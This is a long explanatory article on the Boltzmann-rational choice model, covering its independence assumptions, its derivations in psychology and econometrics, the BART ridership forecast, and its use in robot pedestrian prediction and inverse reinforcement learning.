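# Boltzmann-rational models of human choice in robotics and econometrics, and where the independent-noise assumption fails

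## The Boltzmann choice model and what it assumes independent

The Boltzmann choice model predicts what people choose. It gives each option a number for how much the person values it, and a higher number makes the person more likely, but never certain, to choose that option. Transport economists use it to forecast how many commuters will drive and how many will take the bus. Roboticists use it to guess where a pedestrian is heading. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe it as the standard model of the people whose judgements train language models. Economists call it the multinomial logit model, computer scientists call it softmax, and roboticists call it noisy rationality or Boltzmann rationality. The name "Boltzmann" comes from a distribution in statistical mechanics with the same form, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues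 (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

A robot moving near people can use such a formula to predict where they will go. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) flew a small quadcopter through a room where a person was walking. To keep clear, the quadcopter needs to forecast where the person will be a few seconds later, which depends on where the person is going. The simplest assumption is that people always take the most direct path to their goal, but it fails when someone does something odd. In one of the paper's scenarios, the person swerves around a coffee spill that is missing from the robot's model of the room.

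A model that assumes people choose perfectly gives zero probability to any step off the direct path to their goal. Suppose a robot using this model has a list of three places a person might be heading for, and the person sidesteps. If the sidestep happens to lie on the direct path to one of the other places, the robot becomes certain, wrongly, that the person is going there. If it lies on no direct path, the robot rules out all three places and has no forecast left. Some robots did use perfect-choice models, and *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) explains that roboticists moved away from them because people have limited time and computing power and make noisy decisions.

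### The formula

The Boltzmann choice model gives option i the probability

P(i) = exp(βu_i) / Σ_j exp(βu_j)

Here u_i is the utility of option i, which measures how much the person values the option or its outcome. Economists use the term utility, while roboticists call it reward. The sum in the denominator runs over all the available options, so the probabilities add to one. Since the exponential of any number is positive, the swerve around the coffee gets a small probability rather than zero.

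The parameter β, the rationality coefficient, sets how strongly choices follow utility. For example, a person might choose between two routes to work, the better one with utility 0 and the worse one with utility −1. At β = 0 the utilities have no effect, and the person takes the better route with probability 0.50. That probability rises to 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.95 at β = 3. As β grows without limit, it approaches 1, and the model approaches a perfect chooser, who takes the worse route with probability zero.

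The choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the utilities, so routes worth 10 and 9 have the same probabilities as routes worth 0 and −1. The size of β can be interpreted only if the units of utility are known, because doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling β. For this reason, economists often fix β at 1 and estimate the scale of the utilities from the data, so their version of the formula usually omits β.

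The utilities are defined differently in each application. Fisac and colleagues define the utility of a walking step as minus the sum of its length and the distance then remaining to the goal. For a person ten metres from the goal, a one-metre step straight ahead scores −10 and a one-metre step to the side scores about −11.05. This difference is close to the one between the two routes, so the probabilities of 0.73 and 0.95 above would be roughly right for the walker too if those two steps were the only options.

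That score already includes the rest of the walk as well as the single step, which matters when a person makes a series of choices. A trajectory is a whole sequence of situations and actions, such as the path someone walked across the room. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation; "at this corner, go left nine times in ten" is part of one. Modellers have applied the formula to single steps, entire trajectories and entire policies. These are different models of the person, although the formula looks the same.

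### Prediction and inference

Running the formula forwards gives a prediction: from a known goal and a value of β to the probability of each step. Running it backwards gives an inference, from the steps someone took to the goal they probably had. The tool for running it backwards is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | step) ∝ P(step | goal) × P(goal)

On the right, P(goal) is the probability the robot assigned to a goal before the step, and P(step | goal) is the probability the Boltzmann formula gives that step if the person has that goal. The robot multiplies the two for every goal on its list. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the robot then rescales the products to add up to one.

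At a fork, a person going to the station has utility 0 for turning left and −1 for turning right. For a person going to the market, the utilities are reversed. A robot initially gives each destination probability 0.5, then sees the person turn left. With β = 1, the probability of the station rises to 0.73. A second left turn at a similar fork raises it to 0.88, and a right turn after that brings it back to 0.73. With β = 3, the first left turn alone would have raised it to 0.95. So β also determines how much each observed choice changes the robot's estimate, and a robot whose β is too high will become too confident on too little evidence.

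*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to shoppers in a supermarket. In its running example, every item on the shelves is a possible goal, β can be 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5, and all pairs of goal and β start out equally likely. The computer updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observed step. To predict where a shopper will go, it draws a goal and a β according to their current probabilities, simulates a shopper with them, and repeats this for many simulated shoppers in parallel. Their final positions form a map of where the real shopper may be, which the robot uses to plan its path. On a graphics processor, the predictions refresh 125 times a second.

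The starting probabilities need not be equal. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), a model of how people guess one another's goals, gives nearer goals a higher probability before anyone has moved. A researcher can also infer a person's whole reward function from behaviour, rather than a place from a list. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. According to *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), researchers in that field have assumed that people act either optimally or with Boltzmann noise.

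### What "independent noise" covers

In economics, the noise in the formula represents everything the modeller does not observe. The person values option i at u_i plus a random error, and takes the option with the highest total. If the errors are independent, equally spread, and follow a roughly bell-shaped curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities match the Boltzmann formula exactly. A larger β means smaller errors. At β = 1 their standard deviation is about 1.28, which is more than the difference between the two routes to work, and at β = 3 it is about 0.43.

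The word "independent" covers more than one assumption here. In the chapter *The Multinomial Logit Model* of *A Self Instructing Course in Mode Choice Modeling*, written for the US Department of Transportation, Koppelman and Bhat (2006) treat independence across alternatives and independence across observations as separate assumptions. "Identically distributed", which usually appears alongside "independent", adds the assumption that the amount of noise stays the same. A person's choices can violate any one of these assumptions and still satisfy the others.

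Independence across options means that knowing the error in valuing one option doesn't help predict the error in valuing another. Bhat's counterexample in *Flexible Model Structures for Discrete Choice Analysis* is a traveller who dislikes the lack of privacy on public transport. The modeller knows fares and travel times but has no figure for privacy, so this dislike lowers the traveller's error terms for both bus and train. If the bus were removed, such a traveller would most likely go by car, but the formula would split the lost bus trips between car and train in proportion to their previous shares.

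Independence across choices means that, given the utilities and the situation, one choice gives no information about the next. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a person who walks to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the best, yet the person takes A four days in a row. An observer would expect A on the fifth day, but the Boltzmann model, with the rewards known and fixed, still predicts B with high confidence. In the two-route example with β = 3, four days in a row on the worse route have a probability of about five in a million, yet after they happen the model still gives the better route a probability of 0.95 on day five.

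When economists first took up the formula, this assumption caused them fewer problems because they often had one choice from each of many people. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, pointed out that two stories lead to the same mathematics. In one, a single person draws a fresh set of utilities at every choice. In the other, an experimenter picks different people at random, each with fixed utilities, and offers each of them one choice. In the second story nobody makes mistakes and choices vary because people differ, so independence means only that one person's choice gives no information about another's. The two stories make different predictions when the same people choose again, because people with fixed utilities keep the same tastes from one choice to the next. Bhat's examples of people with different tastes include the extremely time-conscious and the laid back, and these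 traits don't change overnight. The lecture slides *Discrete Panel Data* show that the simple model multiplies the probabilities of a person's successive choices as though each came from a new person, even though the unobserved factors persist.

A robot that infers goals multiplies the probabilities of separate choices in the same way. If someone turns left at ten forks out of habit, the model counts ten pieces of evidence for whatever goal lies to the left. At β = 1, the odds for the station in the earlier example would be about 22,000 to one, even though the habit may have settled all ten turns at once. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) makes the general point that repeated suboptimal actions distort an inference that assumes noisy rationality. One remedy is to include the dependence in the formula. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect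 Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which fits the Boltzmann rule to the choices of AI systems, adds a bonus for repeating the previous action, so that a tendency to repeat is not mistaken for a preference.

Constant noise is the assumption that β is the same for every person, situation and moment. A shopper who glances at a phone while walking violates this assumption, because for a few seconds their steps have little to do with any shelf. Lu and colleagues let their estimate of β vary with the shopper's behaviour, but Horter and colleagues report that language model training typically uses one fixed β for all annotators and comparisons.

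A fixed β can match a person's average choices and still mispredict their choices each day. Suppose a commuter is attentive on half of all mornings, with β = 3, and too sleepy to care on the other half, with β = 0. Over a year, this person takes the better route about 73% of the time. A constant β of 1 predicts the same figure, so the yearly total would not reveal the error. But the constant-β model predicts the worse route more than five times too often on attentive mornings, and the better route far too often on sleepy ones. This is easy to fix if the modeller can tell which mornings are which, but usually they can't.

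### Where the errors centre

The model also makes an assumption that is seldom listed, perhaps because it is implicit in the formula. For any β above zero, the option with the highest utility is the most likely choice. People may choose a worse option, but no amount of noise makes that option more likely than the best one. The NIPE paper acknowledges this limit in its own model, which can account for "non-systematic deviations from optimality" but not systematic ones.

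Kwon and colleagues give a simple case where this fails. When people choose between a certain $100 and an 80% chance of $130, they tend to take the $100, even though the gamble is worth $104 on average. If utility is expected money, no value of β reproduces this preference. Lowering β only moves the prediction towards fifty-fifty, so the model can only treat a consistent preference for the lower-valued option as a large amount of noise.

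An economist could fairly object that these people are making no error. They dislike risk, so the $100 has higher utility for them, and the mistake was to use dollars as the measure of utility in the formula. Econometric models usually make a similar allowance by giving every option but one its own constant, estimated from the data. If people tend to drive more than cost and time explain, the constant for driving captures that tendency, and the choice probabilities fit. The constant doesn't show whether people like driving or misjudge how long the bus takes, though that may not matter for a traffic forecast.

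Treating a consistent mistake as a preference matters more when the robot is supposed to help. If a person keeps taking the slow route because they believe it is the fast one, a robot that includes this mistake in their utility will guide them down the slow route. Often the utility has no constant term that could absorb such a mistake. In the quadcopter's model, the utility of a step depends only on distance, so the model treats anything that consistently makes a walker veer to one side, such as a spill or a habit, as noise.

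## How psychology and economics arrived at the formula

The Boltzmann formula came from psychologists' attempts to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample. Psychologists, economists and engineers have since derived it from a rule about odds, a particular distribution of errors, and a cost of gathering information. These derivations give the same choice probabilities, but the noise, and so β, means something different in each.

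### Thurstone's fluctuating impressions

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that people are inconsistent. Someone who compares the same two handwriting specimens on different days may prefer A on one day and B on the next. Thurstone concluded that a specimen does not make a fixed impression on the observer. The impression fluctuates around a typical value, and the observer prefers whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. The closer the typical values are, the more often the observer's judgement will flip, so the proportion of judgements in favour of A measures the distance between the two:

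S_A − S_B = x √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

Here S_A and S_B are the typical values, σ_A and σ_B are the spreads of the impressions around them, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations when the observer judges both specimens together. The number x comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, and is 0 if the observer prefers A half the time, about 1 if 84% of the time, and about 2 if 98% of the time.

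Excellence in handwriting has no natural unit, so Thurstone defined its scale as the one on which impressions of a specimen form a bell curve. He did not present the curve as a discovery about the mind, and he suggested that others try different shapes.

Thurstone introduced independence in 1927 to simplify the calculation. If every pair of specimens had its own correlation r, each new pair would add an unknown along with each observation, and nobody could solve for the scale. An observer in a generous mood rates both specimens higher than usual, which makes r positive, but an unusually fine specimen can also make the one beside it look worse, which makes r negative. For complex material such as handwriting, Thurstone thought it safe to set r to zero. For the same ease of calculation, the simplest version of the law assumes that the noise has the same spread for every specimen, though Thurstone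 warned against assuming this without an experimental test.

### Luce's constant odds

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce modeled choice probabilities directly, without Thurstone's fluctuating impressions. He assumed that the odds between two options are the same in every choice set that contains both. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. Yellott (1977) remarks in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that Luce's approach seems at first glance unrelated to Thurstone's.

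This assumption is enough to produce a formula. Suppose a canteen customer picks soup over a sandwich with odds of two to one, and salad over a sandwich with even odds. Take the sandwich as a benchmark, and give each option a weight w equal to its odds against the benchmark. The weights are 2 for soup, 1 for salad and 1 for the sandwich itself. When the canteen offers all three, the odds stay the same, so P(soup) is twice P(sandwich), and P(salad) equals P(sandwich). Since the three probabilities add to one,

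P(sandwich) × (2 + 1 + 1) = 1

The sandwich therefore has probability 0.25, as does the salad, and soup has 0.5. The same steps work for any number of options and give

P(i) = w_i / Σ_j w_j

The formula also covers choice sets without the benchmark. If the sandwiches run out, the odds of soup against salad are still two to one, so the sandwich's weight drops out of the sum. An experimenter can test this prediction, because it follows from the two earlier comparisons rather than from watching the customer choose between soup and salad alone.

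The classical tests of Luce's rule need data on every possible choice set, or on every pair. Real datasets rarely contain either, and in some, nobody picks a certain option, so its probability is zero. In *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) worked out what the rule implies for any collection of choice sets, including those where some options have zero probability.

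Any positive weight w_i can be written in the Boltzmann form exp(βu_i) by defining utility as u_i = log(w_i)/β. At β = 1, soup has utility 0.69 and the other two have utility 0. Doubling every weight adds the same constant to every utility and leaves the probabilities unchanged, which is why the Boltzmann model depends only on differences in utility.

So far the exponential adds no assumption, because the utilities only restate the odds. It becomes an assumption about behaviour when the modeller specifies what utility consists of. For example, if every minute of travel subtracts the same amount of utility, then ten extra minutes always change the odds by the same factor, whether the trip takes twenty minutes or two hours. The University of Chicago lecture notes *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) follow Luce's route and separately list one such assumption, that the logarithm of an option's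 odds against the benchmark equals the option's value minus the benchmark's. This makes the choice of benchmark irrelevant.

### Marschak and the inconsistent consumer

Economists of the time had a well-developed theory of consumers, but it assumed that people had fixed rankings and always followed them. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen had proposed in 1936 that a hesitant consumer has a probability of choosing one thing over another. According to Lenfant (2018), in *Probabilising the consumer*, other economists hardly mentioned this idea before 1950. Meanwhile, statisticians were building similar models for insects. Greene's history of the econometrics of yes-or-no outcomes starts with Chester Bliss, who in 1934 related the dose of a pesticide to whether a pest dies or survives.

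The economist Jacob Marschak did most to bring the psychologists' work into economics. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958), he and the philosopher Donald Davidson started from the same fact as Thurstone, that a person does not always choose the same way when the circumstances seem the same in every relevant respect. An economist could call the odd choice a mistake, or argue that the options were different after all, since a dollar now is not quite the same as a dollar in ten minutes. An economist could also treat every reversal as indifference, but Davidson and Marschak thought people would then count as indifferent about nearly everything.

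They chose to make the inconsistency part of the theory and use it to measure utility. In their definition, the utility difference between a and b is at least as large as the one between c and d exactly when the person chooses a over b at least as reliably as c over d:

P(a over b) ≥ P(c over d) if and only if u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d)

The definition fails when a choice is certain. Everyone takes six cents over five and thousands of dollars over nothing, so both choices have probability 1. The definition therefore makes the two utility differences equal, which Davidson and Marschak called absurd. They had to exclude certain choices.

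The Boltzmann model has trouble with the same example. Suppose utility is money, and β is low enough for people to hesitate over a difference of $100. The model then predicts that they will take five cents over six almost half the time. People hesitate when options are hard to compare, but under the formula, all hesitation reflects a small difference in utility. According to Lenfant, Marschak recognised a related limit: observed choices alone cannot show whether a person knows too little about two options or finds them equally good.

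Marschak also helped connect Luce's rule with Thurstone's fluctuating impressions. Economists call a model with a random error in each option's utility a random utility model. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, proved that any set of choice probabilities that follows Luce's rule can come from a random utility model. But McFadden notes that they proved only that suitable errors exist and did not construct them.

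Daniel McFadden writes in *Biographical*, an essay for the Nobel Foundation, that in 1964 he built an econometric model for Phoebe Cottingham, a graduate student who needed a way to analyse data on the California highway department's choices of freeway routes. He based the model on Luce's axiom and used the work of Thurstone and Marschak to link it to the economic theory of choice. It became the multinomial logit model, which was later best known for its application to commuters.

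### Deriving the formula from Gumbel noise

Luce already knew that the new rule and Thurstone's simplest law gave almost the same probabilities for choices between two options. With a suitable spread for the normal noise, the probabilities differ by at most about one percentage point.

The two models differ much more, in relative terms, for very unlikely choices. At β = 1, an option that is worse by 10 units of utility has a probability of about 45 in a million under the Boltzmann formula and about two in a billion under the matching normal noise. A transport forecaster can ignore probabilities this small, but the difference matters to a robot that infers goals by multiplying probabilities. With normal noise, one such choice would count about 20,000 times more heavily against a goal than under the Boltzmann formula.

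The exact match requires noise with a different shape. Eric Holman and the psychologist Anthony Marley found that Gumbel noise produces Luce's rule for choice sets of any size, and Yellott gives a short proof. The Gumbel distribution, in the version needed here, is

P(error ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−βx))

Its variance is π²/(6β²), and its tail is longer on the right than on the left.

The proof becomes easier to follow if each option has an alarm clock. Suppose the clock of option i rings at time

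T_i = exp(−β × (u_i + error_i))

A higher total value means an earlier ring, so taking the option with the highest total is the same as taking the one whose clock rings first. Substituting the Gumbel formula gives the probability that clock i is still silent at time t:

P(T_i > t) = exp(−w_i t), where w_i = exp(βu_i)

This is the waiting time for an event that happens at a constant rate w_i, like a click from a Geiger counter near a steady source. When several such clocks run independently, the next ring comes from clock i with probability equal to its share of the total rate. A clock with rate 2 beside two clocks with rate 1 rings first half the time, just as the customer chose soup half the time. So

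P(i) = w_i / Σ_j w_j = exp(βu_i) / Σ_j exp(βu_j)

Gumbel noise also has a convenient property when someone takes the best of several options. The best total is below x only if every total is below x. Because the errors are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities:

P(best total ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−βx) × Σ_j exp(βu_j)) = exp(−exp(−β(x − U)))

where U = (1/β) log Σ_j exp(βu_j). This is the Gumbel distribution again, with the same spread and a new centre, U. In the example of the two routes to work, with utilities 0 and −1 and β = 1, U is 0.31. With only the better route available, it would be 0. The worse route adds value because on some mornings its error is favourable enough to make it the best choice. This number lets an analyst put a value on a whole set of options, such as all the ways of getting to work.

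Normal noise has no such shortcut, because the largest of several normal variables is not normal. When McFadden surveyed the field in 1976, models with normally distributed tastes and errors were impractical for more than four options. The Boltzmann formula needed only exponentials and a sum, which was a large part of its appeal.

McFadden proved a converse to Marley's result, that independent and identically distributed errors must be Gumbel if the choices follow Luce's rule. The proof needed a technical condition, as did one that Yellott had found independently. Yellott later showed that the converse holds once the data include choices among three options as well as between pairs. With pairs alone, some other, rather contrived distributions produce the same probabilities.

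The converse assumes that the errors are independent. Suppose a person's choices follow Luce's rule exactly, and the same random amount is then added to every option's total. The errors are now correlated, but the highest total is still the highest, so every choice stays the same. Thurstone's observer in a generous mood is an example, if the mood raises both specimens' totals equally. Yellott concluded that the error distribution cannot be identified from choices without assuming independence. A good fit to the formula therefore does not show that the errors are independent. Correlation does change choices when only some options share an error, as the bus and the train do for the traveller who misses privacy.

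Yellott also found that an assumption weaker than Luce's still leads to Gumbel noise. If someone is offered a cup of coffee, a cup of tea or a glass of milk, and then a hundred identical servings of each, the probability of choosing coffee should presumably be the same both times. If every serving has its own independent error, the person is in effect comparing the best of a hundred coffees, the best of a hundred teas and the best of a hundred milks. With Gumbel noise, the best of a hundred is exactly as variable as a single serving, and having a hundred servings raises the value of all three drinks by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. With normal noise, the best of a hundred varies less than a single serving, so the person's favourite drink would be chosen more often. It is odd, though, to assume separate errors for identical cups, and in 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu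 objected to Luce's axiom with an example involving similar options.

The Gumbel distribution has gone by several names, which makes the older literature confusing. Yellott calls it the double exponential, while McFadden's survey calls it Weibull, as *Conditional Logit Models* still does. Most statisticians now use "Weibull" for a different distribution, which takes only positive values. If a variable follows that distribution, minus its logarithm follows a Gumbel distribution.

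### One person's noise or a population's variety

The errors in these derivations could represent changes in one person's utilities from choice to choice, or differences in taste across a population. Economists in McFadden's time had a strong reason to prefer the second interpretation. Their theory described people with stable preferences who choose what is best for them, which doesn't fit a person who draws new utilities for every choice. McFadden removed this difficulty in 1976 by pointing out that a population with varied but fixed tastes gives the same probabilities.

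The two cases are formally equivalent because the formula depends only on how often each option comes out ahead. At β = 1, the better route to work comes out ahead in 73% of draws. Whether the draws are 100 mornings for one commuter or 100 commuters on one morning, the analyst records about 73 choices of one route and 27 of the other, and can't tell from those counts which kind of draw produced them.

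Thurstone's work already included both kinds of data. The first case of his law covers one observer who compares the same pair many times, and the second covers a group in which each person judges every pair once. Thurstone thought that extending the law from one observer to a group was probably safe for lifted weights but less certain for handwriting, and that it could fail if the group is "split in some curious way" by prejudices. In his *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, the spread in a specimen's value comes from several hundred judges.

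The meaning of β depends on why choices vary. If one commuter's errors cause the variation, β describes how reliably that commuter picks the better route, and the roboticists' term "rationality coefficient" makes sense. If the variation comes from differences between commuters, β describes how similar their tastes are, and a low β is not evidence of irrationality, because every commuter may be choosing perfectly.

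It also changes what a helpful planner should do. Closing the worse route helps the 27 commuters who took it if they chose it by mistake that morning, but hurts them if they chose it because it passes their children's school. It would also hurt a single commuter whose needs change from day to day and who has to do the school run on 27 mornings out of 100. So even when the noise is drawn afresh for each choice, it need not represent error.

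Econometricians and decision theorists still use both interpretations. Bhattacharya's *The Empirical Content of Binary Choice Models* (2021) defines economic rationality as consistency with utility maximisation by a heterogeneous population, so the variation is between people. In Loomes and Sugden's random preference theory, as Braga describes it in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, each individual has a set of preference orderings and draws one at random for every decision.

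A β estimated from a crowd can give wrong predictions when it is applied to one person over time. Suppose a researcher asks 100 commuters for one choice each, finds the 73–27 split, and sets β to 1. A robot using this β predicts that each commuter will change routes from one day to the next with probability 0.39. But if the commuters have fixed tastes and face the same situation on both days, none of them will change. The robot would predict the crowd's split correctly on both days but overestimate each commuter's chance of switching. In practice, choices vary both between people and within one person over time, and separating the two kinds of variation requires several choices from each person, which economists call panel data.

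### The BART forecast

The population interpretation suited transport planning, where the aim was to predict how many people would use each means of transport. In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden described the existing method, the gravity model. Planners divided a city into zones and assumed that travel between two zones grew with their size and shrank with the travel time between them, much as gravity does with mass and distance. This method discarded details about individuals, such as whether they had access to a car, and was poorly suited to predicting the effects of building a new railway.

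A choice model can handle a new railway more directly. The analyst uses existing trips to estimate how much people care about cost, walking and waiting, calculates the railway's utility from those estimates, and adds one more term to the sum in the formula. In this account people differ in taste, and some of them switch when a fare or travel time reaches a certain level. The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), then under construction around San Francisco, let McFadden test this before the trains ran. His team surveyed travellers in 1972, carried out a larger survey in 1973, and interviewed the people from the larger survey again in 1975, when BART was operating.

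| | Share of work trips on BART |
|---|---|
| Official forecast, 1973 | about 15% |
| Forecast from the choice models | 6.3% |
| Actual share, 1975 | 6.2% |

The official forecast was loosely based on gravity-model calculations, plus what McFadden called "a dollop of BART boosterism", so the comparison probably makes the choice models look somewhat better than they were. Even so, an error of a tenth of a percentage point is remarkable for a forecast made before anyone had used the railway.

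But McFadden also wrote in ACCESS Magazine that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, and so underestimated the importance of getting to stations by car or bus. They had also overestimated how many people would use buses once BART was running. These errors must have largely cancelled out in the total, and there is no reason to expect that to happen in another city.

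Even a forecast without such errors would have tested only part of the model. A citywide share of 6.2% could come from the same small group taking BART every day or from every worker taking it about one day in sixteen, and the formula gives the same total in both cases. That total may be enough to decide how many trains to run, but the BART result offers almost no evidence about whether the model can predict what a particular traveller will do tomorrow.

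McFadden gave another reason why forecasts based on self-interest are often approximately right. People misjudge costs and distances, but they learn rules, such as adding up the distances on a map when planning a trip, that protect them from obvious mistakes. Their choices can then resemble those of someone who maximises utility, although they make them in a different way.

### Choosing when information is costly

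In a more recent derivation, choices are noisy because finding the best option takes effort, and beyond some point the extra accuracy isn't worth it. In Ortega and Braun's 2013 work, a decision-maker starts with default probabilities for the options and spends energy changing them. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) cites this work as a theoretical justification for modelling people this way.

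Let q_i be the default probability of option i, meaning the probability that the person would choose it without any thought. The person picks new probabilities P_i to maximise

Σ_i P_i u_i − (1/β) Σ_i P_i log(P_i / q_i)

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the relative entropy, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the defaults. It is zero if the person sticks to the defaults, and it grows as the choice becomes more selective. The factor 1/β is the amount of utility subtracted for each unit of information, so a large β now means that each unit subtracts little.

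At the maximum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one option to another can bring no gain. Adding a little to P_i changes the objective at the rate

u_i − (1/β)(log(P_i / q_i) + 1)

so this rate must be the same for all options. It follows that log(P_i / q_i) equals βu_i plus a constant. Solving for P_i, and making the probabilities add to one, gives

P(i) = q_i exp(βu_i) / Σ_j q_j exp(βu_j)

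If all the defaults are equal, they cancel, and the Boltzmann formula remains.

With the two routes, β = 1 and equal defaults, a commuter who doesn't think at all gets an expected utility of −0.50. Perfect accuracy would add 0.50, but the effort of getting the information would subtract 0.69, leaving the commuter worse off than not thinking. The best compromise is to take the better route with probability 0.73, which adds 0.23 to expected utility and subtracts 0.11 for effort. A commuter who decides optimally therefore still takes the worse route on about a quarter of mornings.

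Unequal defaults can change the prediction considerably. Suppose the commuter, left to habit, would take the worse route 80% of the time. At β = 1, the probability of the better route falls from 0.73 to 0.40, so the worse route becomes the more likely choice, which the plain Boltzmann model can never predict. At β = 3, where information is easier to acquire, the probability of the better route rises to 0.83.

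An observer would struggle to detect the habit from choices at β = 1 alone. The default has the same effect as adding (1/β) log q_i to the utility of each option, which here gives the worse route a bonus of 1.39. A robot that assumes equal defaults would conclude that the commuter likes that route better. The observer can distinguish habit from preference if the stakes change. When being late matters ten times as much, a habit of fixed strength loses most of its influence, while a real preference that grows with the stakes does not.

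In 2015, Matějka and McKay derived a similar formula that explains where the defaults come from. Their model describes a person who is uncertain what the options are worth and must put effort into finding out. An option's default probability is the average probability that the person chooses it across all the situations that might arise, which depends on what the person expected beforehand. If the options look alike before the person investigates, the defaults are equal and the formula reduces to the ordinary one.

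When all options are equally likely by default, the information cost is equivalent to a reward for random choices (high entropy). Roboticists later applied the same trade-off to whole trajectories.

This derivation places the noise within one person, so it suits a robot watching a single pedestrian better than the population interpretation does. But its information cost applies to only one choice. A commuter who checks a map on Monday and wrongly concludes that the slow route is faster has no reason to check again on Tuesday, and may take the slow route all week. The information cost can explain Monday's mistake, but the later mistakes follow from it and are not independent draws.

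## From single choices to a stream of control inputs

A person crossing a room makes many small choices, and each step changes the options for the next one. A one-metre step takes the same effort in any direction, so a Boltzmann choice model based only on the immediate reward of each step would predict aimless wandering. To apply the model to movement, a modeller has to give each step a utility that includes the rewards that follow it.

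The usual utility for this purpose is the Q-value, the total reward a person can expect from taking an action now and acting well afterwards. It depends on the state, which means everything about the present situation that matters for what follows, such as where the person is standing. The walking score that Fisac and colleagues gave their quadcopter is a Q-value. For a step u from position x, with the goal at g, it is

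Q(x, u) = −|u| − |x + u − g|

The first term is the length of the step and the second is the straight-line distance that remains. Suppose the goal is 5 metres away and the person can take a one-metre step in any of four directions. The Boltzmann formula then gives these probabilities:

| Step | Q-value | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −5 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
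| To the left | −6.10 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| To the right | −6.10 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Away from the goal | −7 | 0.08 | 0.002 |

Small differences in a single step compound over a walk. If the person repeats this choice until they arrive, the probability that they take five steps straight to the goal is about 6% at β = 1 and about 75% at β = 3.

### Reading goals from movement

Cognitive scientists used this kind of model to explain how people interpret the movements of others. They already had evidence that even infants expect efficient movement. In experiments by Gergely, Csibra and colleagues, infants watched a circle jump over an obstacle to reach an object. The experimenters then moved the obstacle out of the way. The infants looked longer when the circle still jumped than when it went straight, which suggests that the detour surprised them.

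Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe expressed this expectation as a formula in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2006). In their method, which they called inverse planning, an observer assumes that an agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the actions.

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested the idea in more detail. Sixteen people watched short animations of a dot moving through a grid with a wall and three marked goals. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, another sixteen people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the dot had been pursuing at an earlier point. The researchers compared the average ratings with the predictions of three versions of inverse planning and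 of a simple rule based only on the dot's last move.

| Model of the observer | Correlation with ratings during the movement | Correlation with ratings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The dot has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| The dot's goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| The dot may make one stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Only the last move matters | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The last-move rule did almost as well as the best model, because a dot's last move usually points towards its goal. The difference came mainly from a few animations. In some of them, the dot went around the wall although a gap in it offered a shorter way to goal B. Its next moves fitted goals A and B equally well, and the last-move rule rated the two goals about equally. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, so they must have taken the earlier detour into account.

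No single model of goals was best in every experiment. In a third experiment, 23 people watched complete paths and predicted how the dot would travel from a new starting point. The model with a stop on the way had a correlation of 0.96 with their ratings, while the fixed-goal model had none.

In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted best at β = 0.5 and the model with changing goals at β = 2, although the dots and the ratings were the same. A model with one fixed goal can explain a detour only as noise, so it needs a lower β. A low β may therefore reflect something missing from the model rather than carelessness in the mover.

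These high correlations are evidence about observers. The experimenters designed the dots' paths, so the results do not show that people walk across rooms this way. Baker and colleagues recommended further work on how closely people's intuitive models of action match how people actually act. Roboticists who use the formula to predict pedestrians need evidence of how people move.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations

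Machine-learning researchers wanted to infer a whole reward function, which is harder than picking a goal from a list because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. For example, if every state has a reward of zero, every action is optimal, so this useless reward function fits any demonstration perfectly.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proposed giving each possible reward function a probability. It models the demonstrator, called the expert, using the Boltzmann formula with ordinary Q-values. These give the value of an action when every later action is optimal, so the modeled expert chooses noisily now but plans as though they will make no further mistakes. The 2006 model by Baker and colleagues instead calculates the value of each position for someone who will keep making noisy moves.

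Ramachandran and Amir multiplied the probabilities of the expert's separate actions because they assumed that the expert follows a stationary policy, one that doesn't change over time or in response to earlier events. Stationarity alone doesn't justify the multiplication, because the actions are independent only for an observer who already knows the policy. For example, a commuter who always takes the slow route follows a stationary policy, but an observer who knows only the commuter's rewards learns something on the first morning that helps predict the second. The multiplication is valid in Ramachandran and Amir's model because the reward function and β together determine the policy completely.

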